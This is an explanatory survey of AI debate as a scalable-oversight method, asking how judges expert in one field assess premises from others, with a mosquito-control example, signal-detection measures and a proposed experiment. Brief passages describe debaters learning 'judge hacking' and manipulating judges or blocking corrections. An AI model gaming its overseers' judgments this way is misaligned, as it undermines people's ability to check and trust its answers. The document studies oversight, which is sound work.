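# Judge expertise mismatch in AI debate on questions that span several fields

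## Debate, its judges and the problem of questions that span fields

AI debate is a method of scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot fully check unaided. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, decides which is right. The judge can know less than the debaters but must be able to tell a good argument from a bad one. That becomes harder when the question draws on several fields and the judge is expert in only one, a situation called expertise mismatch. The answer to such a question depends on premises, which are claims that a person can assess one at a time, and some of these come from fields the judge has never studied.

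### Why people cannot always check an answer

Developers train AI systems partly on ratings. A person or another model rates the system's answers, and training makes the highly rated kinds of answer more frequent, so the result is only as good as the rater. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes how rating gets harder as tasks do. On easy tasks, a person can show the system what to do. On harder ones, the person can only recognise success. For example, someone who could never program a robot to do a backflip can still see whether it has done one. On still harder tasks, an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to find, so a second system has to point it out, and that criticism may itself contain a flaw that somebody has to point out.

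In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael gave the example of a long report on public policy or scientific experimentation. A reader who does not understand the science cannot tell whether the report is correct, so cannot give feedback that would improve it. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) listed lack of domain knowledge among the reasons human answers go wrong, alongside bias and limited time to think. Their example was judging whether an injury amounts to medical malpractice, which takes detailed knowledge of both medicine and law. They added that a question might need "so many areas of specialized expertise that no one person is sufficient". In *AI alignment is a human problem*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues named "expertise-limited verification" as one of five bottlenecks in human supervision.

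### Debate, critique and consultancy, turn by turn

Irving and colleagues defined debate as a zero-sum game between two agents. Both agents see the question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, and might be told, for example, to choose the agent that said the most useful true thing.

"AI safety via debate" illustrates this with a choice of holiday. One agent proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge did not have to think of passports, because one agent had a reason to mention them. The full case for either destination is a large tree of points and counterpoints, and the debate follows one path through it. If both agents are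 strong, each will have steered towards its best line of argument, so the outcome on that path is evidence about the rest of the tree.

Later formats vary the roles. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024), two models argue for opposing answers over a fixed number of rounds, and the judge receives a transcript. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), one player writes a solution and a second attacks it, with an optional rebuttal before the verdict. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the critic can agree with the solution.

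Critique is the shortest of these procedures. The judge sees an answer and one set of objections from an AI system, then gives a verdict. In consultancy, a single AI system argues for one answer with no opponent, in some versions taking the judge's questions as it goes, and then the judge decides. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy in 2023 as the comparison for debate, with a 50% chance that the consultant must argue for the wrong answer. Elasky and colleagues prefer "open" consultancy, in which the system defends an answer it produced itself, because forcing it to defend a falsehood can make consultancy look worse than it is.

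The verdict can then serve as a training signal. Kenton and colleagues sample the judge model eight times on each exchange and average the votes. The player who wrote the solution receives a reward *r*, the share of votes favouring the solution, and the critic receives 1 − *r*. If six of the eight votes favour the solution, the rewards are 0.75 and 0.25. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then makes the model more likely to produce the statements that earned more reward. The same model plays both parts, a method called self-play that also produced the strongest Go programs.

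People are too slow to judge every game, so Irving and colleagues suggested training another model to predict human verdicts. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen et al., 2023) argues more formally that a suitable protocol needs only a bounded number of human judgements, however long the computation being debated. After training, the system can give its opening answer without a debate. But the judge's verdicts, including any regular errors, have already shaped that answer. A debater may even learn judge hacking, which means winning by exploiting those errors instead of by being right.

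### The bet behind debate

Irving and colleagues based their debate proposal on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, a capable opponent can exploit a false statement, and honesty becomes the best strategy. They hoped that at a Nash equilibrium, where neither debater can do better by changing only their own strategy, both would tell the truth as convincingly as they could. They treated the claim as something to test in each setting.

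Part of their case for debate is mathematical. They model the judge as an algorithm *H* that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question *q*. Working alone, the judge can settle only questions of the form *H*(*q*). If one system offers an answer *x* for the judge to check, the judge can settle whether some *x* exists that passes, written ∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*). These are the problems in the class NP. If an opponent may then reply with any *y*, the form becomes ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*), meaning some answer survives every reply. With a polynomial number of alternating turns and perfect play, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

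A debate over how many prime numbers there are up to a large number shows how a weak judge can settle a large question. One debater states the total and how many of the primes lie in the lower half of the range. If the total is false, the count for at least one half must also be false, and the opponent picks a half whose count is false. The first debater then splits that half in the same way, and this repeats until the dispute concerns a single number. The judge only has to add, subtract and check whether that number is prime.

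The proof assumes that the judge can tell whether the final disputed statement is true. In the prime-counting game, that statement is always of the same kind, but a debate on a question that spans fields may end on a point about mosquito eggs or one about discount rates, and the debaters can partly influence which.

Irving and colleagues identified several versions of this difficulty. A judge may start with a false belief, and the argument against it may use premises that both debaters accept but the judge does not. An argument may also depend on concepts the judge lacks. In their example from category theory, a judge who does not know the terms can still check that a conclusion follows from statements both debaters accept. But they conceded that people routinely reason with complex concepts in ways nobody can formalise. Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward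 modeling*, asked whether debate's central assumption holds outside domains where facts are easy to check.

### What debate needs from a judge

Irving and Askell shifted attention from the debaters to the judges. In their account, judges have to follow arguments they could not have invented, check that the arguments are consistent with one another and with known facts, and change position when an argument exposes a bias. Judges also need something to check the debaters' claims against. For example, if only the debaters saw a coin land, the judge cannot learn from their arguments which side came up.

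They expected debate to amplify a judge's strengths or weaknesses. A strong judge would reason better with debate than alone, while debaters would exploit a weak judge's biases and make them worse. That suggests debate works above some threshold of judge ability and fails below it, though they called this only an intuition and allowed that the threshold could differ widely from question to question.

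Their most important point about expertise mismatch is that the ability to judge is different from knowledge. They noted that expertise often fails to carry over from one field to another, but skill at evaluating arguments might. If it does, a good judge from any field could handle premises from the others. They listed this as an open question and proposed experiments in which two experts debate before a layperson. A layperson is equally ignorant of every premise, but the judge of a question that spans fields often knows one part of it very well and may bring that field's idea of good evidence to the other parts.

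### A question with three fields in it

Suppose a city asks whether releasing *Aedes aegypti* mosquitoes that carry the bacterium *Wolbachia* will save it more money than it costs. This mosquito spreads dengue, a viral disease. According to an Associated Press report in The Straits Times, *Scientists report strong new evidence that specially bred mosquitoes can fend off dengue* (2026), *Wolbachia* is common in other insects, harmless to people, and sharply reduces this mosquito's ability to pass on the virus. Padilha, Garcia and colleagues (2026) explain in *Wolbachia introgression in Rio de Janeiro remains at sub-optimal levels* that females pass the bacterium to their offspring. Uninfected females that mate with infected males have no offspring, which gives infected females an advantage. With luck, the bacterium will persist after the city stops the releases.

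The entomological premise is that *Wolbachia* stays in the mosquito population, and findings from two neighbouring Brazilian cities conflict on this. Anders, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Term Durability and Public Health Impact of City-Wide wMel Wolbachia Mosquito Releases*, found the bacterium in at least 95% of *Aedes aegypti* in every Niterói neighbourhood they checked about four years after releases ended. In Rio de Janeiro, Padilha and colleagues found it in about 10% of the mosquitoes they trapped in 12 neighbourhoods, half of which had received releases. Mosquito numbers there had crashed 30 months earlier, probably because of a new larvicide. Mosquitoes without the bacterium soon recovered, but those with it did not, perhaps because *Wolbachia* makes their eggs less viable. Anders and colleagues note that both cities received the same line of mosquitoes and say the reasons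 for the difference are not fully understood.

The evidence is stronger for the epidemiological premise, that dengue falls where the bacterium persists. *Efficacy of Wolbachia-infected mosquito deployments for the control of dengue* (2021) reports a trial in Yogyakarta, Indonesia, in which researchers randomly assigned 24 areas to releases or to ordinary mosquito control alone, then tested people who came to clinics with a fever. Dengue was found in 67 of 2,905 patients from the release areas and 318 of 3,401 from the others, a protective efficacy of 77.1%. Davis (2026), in *Results From Brazilian Trial Build Strong Case for Widespread Deployment*, reports 68.5% effectiveness against dengue infection in a randomised trial among almost 6,000 schoolchildren in Belo Horizonte, Brazil. The Yogyakarta team enrolled patients only after the bacterium was established, so the 77.1% applies to a city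 where the entomological premise already holds.

The economic case for these programmes assumes that the illness they avert is worth more than they cost. Turner, Hung and colleagues (2026), in *The cost-effectiveness of Wolbachia-based biocontrol interventions for dengue*, reviewed nine economic evaluations. For programmes that replace the local mosquitoes, estimates of the benefit to society ranged from $0.19 to $4.68 for each dollar spent. The lowest estimate was for Port Vila in Vanuatu, where releases would cover only about 54,000 people at a high cost per head. Several evaluations took an effectiveness of 75–77% from the Yogyakarta research. They typically assumed ten years of protection, about as long as the bacterium had lasted in northern Australia when the first evaluation appeared.

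The economist's calculation therefore depends on the other two premises. As an illustration with round figures and no discounting, a city of a million people might have 10,000 dengue cases a year, each costing society $300, and a programme that costs $10 per person. If releases prevent 75% of cases for ten years, they avert $22.5 million of illness for $10 million. If protection ends after two and a half years, about when the bacterium declined in Rio, they avert only $5.6 million, so the answer changes from yes to no.

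An economist judging the debate can check whether the discount rate is reasonable, whether the benefits include lost wages as well as hospital bills, and whether a small city could match a large one's cost per person. But the economist would struggle to judge whether protection would last ten years. One debater cites Niterói and the other cites Rio, both accurately, and choosing between them requires knowledge of larvicides and egg survival.

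An entomologist judging the debate can ask which larvicide the city uses, or how far to trust a 92% reading from Niterói's newest release area that came from 24 larvae. The same judge may not know whether comparing clinic patients with and without dengue gives a fair estimate of protection, or what a lost working day is worth.

An epidemiologist would be familiar with the clinic comparison and would notice that Niterói's 89% fall in reported dengue is a before-and-after figure, which the natural rise and fall of epidemics can distort. But this judge would have little basis for predicting whether the bacterium would survive a change of larvicide, or for auditing the valuation of illness. Real dengue specialists learn a good deal from neighbouring fields, so the boundaries between fields are less sharp than this example suggests, but few people could check all three premises to a professional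 standard.

A judge can be too strict or too lenient with a premise from another field. The entomologist may regard the value of lost work as guesswork and vote against releases that would have paid for themselves. The economist may accept the ten-year figure because published evaluations use it, and vote for a programme that turns out as Rio's did. Either judge is discounting unevenly if they would have held equally strong evidence from their own field to a different standard.

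The opposing debater is supposed to correct each error. The debater who favours releases has a reason to show the entomologist where the valuation comes from, and the debater who opposes them has a reason to tell the economist about Rio. When asked whether training debaters to win would teach them to manipulate, Michael replied that one has to rely on the other debater to point out the manipulation.

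When a debater corrects an opponent's claim in a field the judge doesn't know, the correction comes from that same unfamiliar field. Elasky and colleagues distinguish between a judge who treats a critic's point as a claim to verify and one who treats it as testimony to summarise. A judge who cannot verify the point may be left with two confident experts who disagree, and the debater who benefits from the judge's mistake will try to keep it from being corrected.

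No published debate experiment appears to have varied whether the judge's field matches the premise's field, so it is an open question whether the opponent's correction would convince a judge from another field. If it would, one competent judge from any of the three fields would be enough. Otherwise, the city needs several experts, for example on a panel of judges from different fields or through decomposition, which sends each premise to its own expert.

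## What uneven discounting is and how to measure it

Uneven discounting means that a judge gives in-field and out-of-field premises different credence, or probability of being true, when the evidence for them is equally strong. In-field premises belong to the judge's field of expertise, and out-of-field premises belong to other fields. A few modest errors from uneven discounting can together produce a wrong verdict.

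### A model with three premises

Suppose the answer to a question is yes only if three premises all hold. Suppose also that the premises are independent, so that learning whether one is true reveals nothing about the others. The probability of yes is then the product of the three:

P(yes) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃

Suppose, for illustration, that the debate warrants a credence of 0.9 in each premise. The credence in the answer should then be 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.73, so a judge who picks the likelier side votes yes.

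Now suppose the judge is expert only in the field of the first premise. The judge holds that premise at 0.9 but lowers the other two to 0.74 by moving each 40% of the way towards 0.5, the point of complete uncertainty. The product falls to 0.9 × 0.74 × 0.74 = 0.49, so the judge votes no while still thinking that every premise is probably true. The verdict changes once the discount passes about 39%. If only one of the three premises were outside the judge's field, the same 40% discount would leave the product at 0.60 and the verdict at yes.

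A judge can make the opposite error by misjudging only one premise. Suppose the third premise contains a flaw and should be rated 0.3, so the answer should be rated 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.24. A judge from another field misses the flaw and rates the premise 0.85. The product rises to 0.69, and the judge votes yes.

The discount helps the debater who needs only one premise to fail, so the wording of the question affects which side benefits. Here a yes requires every premise to hold, so uncertainty pushes the verdict towards no. If the question were instead whether at least one of three things will go wrong, each with a probability of 0.1, the correct figure would be 0.27, but the judge with the 40% discount would put it at 0.51 and vote yes.

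Real premises often depend on one another. For example, the value of the mosquito programme depends on how long the bacterium lasts. The product still gives the right answer if the judge assesses each premise assuming the earlier ones are true.

### When a judge is right to be less certain

A judge who cannot check a claim should be less certain of it than someone who can. This discount counts as bias only to the extent that it exceeds what the judge's evidence justifies.

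Suppose a debater supports a premise with a study. A specialist can see that the study is sound and warrants a credence of 0.9 in the premise. An outsider cannot see this, but knows that about three-quarters of the studies debaters cite are sound and the rest are worthless. A worthless study would leave the premise at 0.5, so the outsider's credence should be 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.80. Lowering the credence from 0.9 to 0.80 is therefore reasonable, but lowering it further to 0.74 is not.

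In the three-premise model, the reasonable part of this discount does not change the verdict. With both out-of-field premises at 0.80, the product is 0.58, so the judge still votes yes. The judge votes no only after taking off the extra 0.06.

Researchers can't read the warranted credence off a real transcript, but they can check calibration by comparing a judge's credences with how often the claims turn out to be true. A judge who holds a set of out-of-field premises at about 0.74 is too cautious if 80% of them are true and too trusting if 60% are. Running the same check on in-field premises shows whether the error is specific to other fields or general. The check is fair only if the judges know roughly what share of the premises is true, because a judge who expects half of them to be false has good reason to be wary.

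### Lost discernment and a shifted leaning

A judge can do worse on premises outside its field in two ways. It may be less able to tell sound premises from flawed ones (discernment), or it may become more inclined to accept or reject premises regardless of whether they are sound (leaning). Signal detection theory, a standard method in the psychology of perception and memory, measures the two separately.

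It starts from two rates. The hit rate *H* is the share of sound premises that the judge accepts, and the false-alarm rate *F* is the share of flawed premises that the judge accepts. A function *z* converts each rate into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so that *z*(0.5) = 0, *z*(0.85) = 1.04 and *z*(0.15) = −1.04. Then:

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −(*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)) / 2

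*d′* measures discernment and is zero when the judge accepts sound and flawed premises equally often. *c* measures leaning and is positive for a judge inclined to reject premises and negative for one inclined to accept them. The table gives invented figures for one judge's in-field performance and three ways it might change on out-of-field premises. The last column assumes half of the premises are sound.

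| Premises and judge | *H* | *F* | *d′* | *c* | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-field | 85% | 15% | 2.07 | 0.00 | 85% |
| Out-of-field, too strict | 70% | 6% | 2.08 | +0.52 | 82% |
| Out-of-field, too lenient | 94% | 30% | 2.08 | −0.52 | 82% |
| Out-of-field, less discerning | 70% | 30% | 1.05 | 0.00 | 70% |

The strict judge and the less discerning judge accept the same share of sound premises, so an experiment that used only sound premises would not distinguish them. Accuracy would not distinguish the strict judge from the lenient one, because they have the same score but make opposite mistakes. The right remedy depends on the kind of judge, since a strict judge could improve by learning how often claims from the other field are correct, whereas a less discerning judge needs more knowledge or help from someone who has it.

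Two recent experiments on AI judges found large shifts in leaning that accuracy or error detection alone would have hidden. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 14 AI models whether a proposed answer to a question about an image was correct, and in some conditions included a plausible explanation with the answer. The explanations lowered the rejection rate for wrong answers by 12.5 to 13.8 percentage points on average, but accuracy fell by less than two points because the models also accepted more right answers. On average, *c* fell by 0.39 to 0.45, with no clear change in *d′*.

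*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found a shift in the opposite direction. Five AI models checked restaurant recommendations against a user's criteria. Each recommendation came with an account of the checking, which the researchers made more or less detailed. More detailed accounts led some models to reject more often, and the most susceptible model's rejection of correct recommendations rose from 58% to 96%. The five models together caught at least 99% of the planted errors throughout. (The researchers count a rejection as the "yes" response, so a negative *c* in their results means a leaning to reject.) The models could always see the customer review that exposed each error, so discernment had little room to fall. A flaw in a field the judge has never studied would be much harder to see. Neither experiment varied the judge's expertise, so they support the choice of measure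 more than any prediction about experts.

Simpler measures, such as the gap between *H* and *F*, can mislead. If the in-field judge in the table became much stricter, accepting 32% of sound premises and 0.6% of flawed ones, the gap would shrink from 70 points to 31 with almost no change in *d′*. Research on belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable, had this problem. Studies had repeatedly found a larger gap between acceptance rates for valid and invalid arguments when the conclusions were unbelievable, and most theories explained this as better reasoning about such arguments. In *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (2018), Trippas, Kellen and colleagues used signal detection to reanalyse 22 studies with 993 participants. They found that believability did not generally change people's ability to tell valid arguments from invalid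 ones, although its effect varied with individual reasoning ability.

Another simple measure is the share of a judge's errors that are wrong acceptances. Elasky and colleagues found that wrong acceptances made up at least 70% of errors in 14 of the 20 conditions they reviewed. Unlike *H* and *F*, this share depends partly on how many of the answers being judged were wrong.

*Concerns with the SDT approach to causal conditional reasoning* points out that, in signal detection analysis, a stricter threshold and a weaker impression of the evidence can produce identical data. A positive *c* for out-of-field premises would therefore show that the judge leans towards rejecting them, but not whether the judge demands more proof from other fields or finds their proof less convincing.

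### An experiment that crosses the judge's field with the premise's field

A direct test needs judges from two fields and debates that contain premises from both. Suppose researchers recruit biologists and physicists as judges and write questions whose answer is yes only if one biological premise and one physical premise both hold. For example, whether a new microscope can follow a single protein through a living cell might depend on whether the fluorescent label leaves the protein working normally and gives off enough light to locate the protein precisely.

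In half of the debates, both premises are sound. A quarter have a flaw in the biological premise, and the remaining quarter have a flaw in the physical premise. One AI debater argues for yes and another for no, and both groups of judges read the same saved transcripts. Each premise is in-field for one group and out-of-field for the other.

The judges give their credence in each premise and in the final answer, before and after reading. Some debate experiments already measure judgments before and after. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked judges for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100 each time, and *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compares initial and final judgments. Both recorded a verdict on the claim under debate, but not separate credences for its premises.

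Researchers can measure how far the debate moved a judge by the change in log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the judge's probability for an answer. A judge who goes from 0.5 to 0.9 after hearing an argument has moved by 2.20. A judge who goes from 0.5 to 0.74 after hearing the same argument has moved by 1.05, so gave it less than half the weight.

Judges who reject a premise should also say where the flaw is, because a judge who is suspicious of everything will reject flawed premises without finding the flaw. Chen and colleagues checked this and found that 98% of correct rejections named the criterion the recommendation had violated.

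The measure of uneven discounting is the interaction between the judge's field and the premise's field, which is how much the gap between biology and physics premises changes when the judges are physicists instead of biologists. The invented figures below show why. They assume that physics premises lose 0.10 because they are harder to defend, that physicists take 0.05 off every premise because they are stricter, and that every judge takes off a further 0.08 for a premise outside their field.

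| Average credence in sound premises | Biology premises | Physics premises |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Physicists | 0.72 | 0.70 |

Researchers who tested only biologists would find a gap of 0.18 in favour of biology, more than twice the true penalty. Researchers who tested only physicists would find that they trust biology slightly more than physics, and might conclude that no penalty exists. The interaction is (0.85 − 0.67) − (0.72 − 0.70) = 0.16, and half of that is 0.08, the penalty used to construct the figures. The difficulty of physics and the strictness of physicists both cancel out. Running the same comparison on *d′* and *c* would show which of the two the mismatch affects.

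Psychologists have used this kind of design on other questions. In *Culture Shapes How We Look at Faces*, Western Caucasian and East Asian observers tried to recognise faces of both groups. Neither the observers' culture nor the race of the face alone had a significant effect on *d′*, but their interaction did, because each group recognised faces of its own race better.

Research on news offers a closer parallel. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) compared, across 31 samples from 14 papers, how people rated true and false headlines that favoured their own political side or the other. People were much more sceptical of headlines that favoured the other side, by 0.78 standard deviations, but they told true from false about equally well in both cases. Expertise mismatch may do more damage, because a partisan with a motive to doubt the other side's news may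 still know enough to assess it, whereas a physicist who doubts a claim about fluorescent proteins may not.

### What the design has to control

Crossing the fields removes average differences in difficulty, because every premise appears in both conditions. It also removes most effects of length, as long as length affects both groups of judges alike. But experts may lose patience with a long explanation of something they already know, so giving each premise about the same number of words is safer. Carro and colleagues told their debaters to keep each turn within 100 words and swapped the order of the arguments so that neither side gained from its position. In a debate across fields, the debater arguing for "no" should also attack both premises equally hard. Otherwise, judges may doubt a premise only because it received more criticism.

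Prior knowledge is harder to deal with because it is a large part of expertise. A biologist may already know that a biological premise is true and learn nothing from the debate. Researchers can use findings too recent for most specialists to have read, and leave out any premise that a judge recognises. They should also test the judges on both fields instead of relying on their degrees. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) found in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* that one of the five people they hired to answer specialised exam questions scored 84% without help, against 57% for the other four. They left that person out of the results.

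Judges may also work out that no debate contains two flaws. A biologist who found the biological flaw could then declare the physics sound without reading it. To make that shortcut unreliable, researchers could add a few debates with flaws in both premises and leave them out of the main analysis.

To separate warranted caution from bias, the researchers could attach to some premises the opinion of a specialist with a known track record. Suppose the judges know that three-quarters of the premises in this design are sound, and a specialist who is right 80% of the time calls a premise sound. Bayes' rule then gives a credence of (0.75 × 0.8) / (0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2) = 0.92. A judge with no other information should start the debate near 0.92, and a physicist who starts at 0.75 on a biological premise has given the specialist's opinion no weight.

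### How many judges it needs

The number of judges needed depends on the pattern the researchers expect. *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?* gives estimates for two groups of people who each respond under two conditions. The estimates assume an effect of 0.4 standard deviations, which is typical of psychology, and an 80% chance of detecting it. If each group favours its own field, 27 judges per group are enough to detect the interaction alone. Detecting the effect within each group as well takes 67 per group. If only one group shows the effect, as the biologists do in the invented figures, it takes 100 per group. If the effect were only 0.15, the average in a recent replication of 28 published findings, these numbers would be about seven times as large.

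The debates are a sample too, so a result from five questions might be peculiar to those five, however many judges take part. In *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models* (2018), Brysbaert and Stevens recommend at least 1,600 observations per condition, for example from 40 people who each respond to 40 items. They derived this from reaction-time experiments, in which one response takes about a second, so it is only a rough guide to judgments of long arguments.

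With 100 judges from each field and eight debates per judge, the experiment would produce 1,600 ratings of in-field premises and 1,600 of out-of-field ones. If the researchers wrote 40 questions, about 40 judges would read each. Eight debates is a reasonable load, since participants in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* completed 8.8 on average. Only 400 of the 1,600 ratings in each condition would be of flawed premises, so the estimate of *F* would be less precise than that of *H*. Each judge would see only two flawed premises from each field, too few for a reliable individual *d′*, so the analysis would have to pool the judges in a hierarchical model, which allows for differences between people and between items. Trippas and colleagues recommend such models and found that they work with plain accept-or-reject answers.

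An experiment of this size therefore needs about 130 to 200 specialists, each reading for several hours. This may be one reason why no published debate experiment appears to have used the design. Carro and colleagues collected 507 human judgments, but recruited only people without expertise in the topics. Bowman and colleagues proposed a method that compares non-experts with experts in the same subject, rather than experts in different fields. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study of judges. Five annotators, most of them computer scientists, assessed AI-written research reports. The researchers controlled how close the questions were to each annotator's specialism and found that depth of expertise affected the assessments. The study involved no debate, and five annotators are too few to estimate an interaction.

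AI judges would be cheaper, but a model playing a biologist can still answer physics questions, so researchers would have to find or train models with real gaps in their knowledge.

### Where the flawed premises could come from

The experiment needs flaws that specialists have confirmed and that outsiders are likely to miss. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) contains five datasets of this kind, two of which suit this experiment.

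GPQA Diamond Plus contains 191 difficult questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Each has a correct solution and a deliberately flawed one whose first wrong step is recorded. The researchers asked specialists, most with doctorates, to make the errors subtle enough to fool people with little training in the subject, even those who could search the internet. The dataset therefore provides pairs of correct and flawed arguments for two of the fields the experiment needs.

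CELS contains 452 AI-written arguments about surgery, contract law, evidence law and the constructed language Lojban. At least two people with relevant expertise reviewed every sentence and marked any that seemed untrue, illogical or misleading. This is closer to rating separate premises, but in the surgical arguments the two reviewers disagreed about whether to mark 479 of the 2,383 sentences, about a fifth. An experiment should leave such sentences out, because it would be unclear whether a judge who accepted one had made a mistake.

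Neither dataset consists of questions that combine two fields, so researchers would have to write them. CELS covers both surgery and law and could supply material for malpractice cases, but its legal part has only ten questions.

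## Debates judged by people who lack the subject knowledge

The closest evidence on expertise mismatch comes from debates in which the judge knew less than the debaters about the whole question. Most early experiments created this gap by hiding a text from the judge and letting the debaters quote from it. Later experiments used judges who had the same information as the debaters but were worse at the task. Debate helped fairly often when the judge lacked a text, but much less reliably when the judge lacked a skill. Lacking a skill is closer to the judge's situation when a premise comes from another field.

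### Judges who could not read the passage

In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael explained why some experiments hide a text from the judge. Researchers cannot easily measure whether debate gives correct answers to questions that defeat every expert, so they test whether it helps a non-expert answer as accurately as an expert, an approach known as sandwiching. In the usual version, the "expert" has read a short story and the "non-expert" has not. The questions come from QuALITY, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, mostly about science-fiction stories of around 5,000 words.

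The first results were discouraging. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, gave 194 online workers 90 seconds with a story, too little time to read it. In one condition, the workers also saw excerpts that paid writers had chosen to support each of two answers, and in another, the excerpts and a written argument for each answer. On questions whose wrong answer was especially tempting, accuracy was 68.0% with the story alone, 73.3% with excerpts, and 71.7% with excerpts and arguments. Of the 91 workers who answered a later survey, 21 said they had ignored the arguments, some after finding them too misleading.

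In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish and colleagues added a counter-argument to each argument. They picked the best 16 of 32 trial judges and allowed them five minutes per judgment. The judges were right 72.2% of the time with arguments and counter-arguments and 74.8% without them, not a significant difference.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported the first clear benefit from debate. The judges never saw the story the questions were about, and the debaters, many of them from New York University's debate team, argued live. The judge could comment after each round and decided when to stop, losing a few points for each extra round. Software highlighted exact quotations from the story so that the judge knew they were genuine. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of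 96 consultancies. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, which was not a significant difference. GPT-4 offered little evidence from the story and often repeated quotations it had already used.

Stronger AI debaters removed that obstacle. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument and a second model picked the most persuasive. In the test phase, 21 human judges made 953 judgments. Human judges scored 88% with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with only the question and the two possible answers. AI judges scored 76%, 54% and 48%. Verdicts became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) found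 that training the debaters raised accuracy by a further 4 percentage points, again with judges who could not read the story.

These comparisons somewhat favor debate because the consultants had to defend a false answer half the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports no known public test in which human judges did better with any oversight protocol than by consulting a modern frontier model that chose its own answer.

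### Why a missing passage differs from a missing discipline

A judge who has not read a story still knows how stories generally work. When a debater quotes a character's words, the judge understands them as well as the debater does, and software has confirmed that the quote appears in the text. In the experiments with AI judges, the judges could not see the story but were otherwise meant to be as capable as the debaters.

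When a debate is about a story the judge hasn't read, the gap between what the judge and the debaters know shrinks as the debaters quote from it. Michael and colleagues penalized judges for extra rounds because the debaters could otherwise have revealed the whole story. The debaters revealed about 3.5% of it, which was usually enough for the judge to choose the right answer. A judge who lacks knowledge of a field, such as an economist judging a question about entomology, cannot learn the field from a few quotations.

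On the mosquito question, software could confirm that the debaters had quoted the Niterói and Rio findings correctly, but the economist would still not know which to rely on. An economist who had never heard of the Rio findings would still learn something important from the debate. The hidden-text results therefore carry over to judges who lack the facts behind an out-of-field premise, but they provide little evidence about whether debate helps judges who don't know what those facts mean.

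Khan and colleagues wrote that without verified quotations, a debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer was right, and the judge could not find out. They expected other fields to need other kinds of evidence, such as experimental data in physics. They also warned that strong models may know things that no tool can easily verify.

### Judges who lacked the skill

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested both kinds of gap in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. They drew 128 questions from each of nine tasks, used Gemini Pro 1.5 for the debaters, and tried four models as judges. When the judges could not see a source article, all of them except Gemma 7B, the weakest, did better with debate than when answering alone.

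On text questions where no information was hidden from the judge, in subjects such as mathematics, logic and graduate-level science, the benefit of debate depended on which model judged. GPT-3.5 did better with debate than alone (*p* = 0.037), but Gemini Pro 1.0 did not do significantly better (*p* = 0.1). Gemma and Gemini Pro 1.5 did worse with debate. Gemini Pro 1.5 was judging copies of itself, so there was no skill gap between judge and debaters.

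The researchers also looked at cases where the AI chose which answer to defend. Judges caught its mistakes far more often when an opponent argued against it, but they also rejected more of its correct answers. Overall accuracy was no higher than with an unopposed consultant. Judges may therefore have caught more mistakes partly because they were more inclined to reject the AI's answers in general, rather than because they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

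Debate can leave judges doing no better than chance when the questions are hard enough. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested weak AI judges on three sets of expert-level questions. It focused on cases where two AI systems started with different answers and one was correct, so guessing would score 50%. With standard debate, the judges averaged 49.2%.

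Jiang and colleagues got better results when the AI systems did not compete. Each system looked for exactly where they disagreed, then either kept its answer or adopted the other's. Judges scored 62.1% with this method. According to their analysis, accuracy depends mainly on the two systems, because they usually agree and the judge accepts what they agree on. The researchers assume that both systems are trying to find the truth, which is the assumption debate was designed to avoid.

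Only a few experiments have used human judges with a real gap in skill. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised lay judges' accuracy on unfamiliar science and technology from 41.3% to 57.6%, although about half of the judges started with a false belief about the topic. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes a more extreme gap, in which people who had never programmed judged debates about code. They saw a short Python function, an input and two possible outputs, and decided which output was correct. They could question the AI systems and use a search engine.

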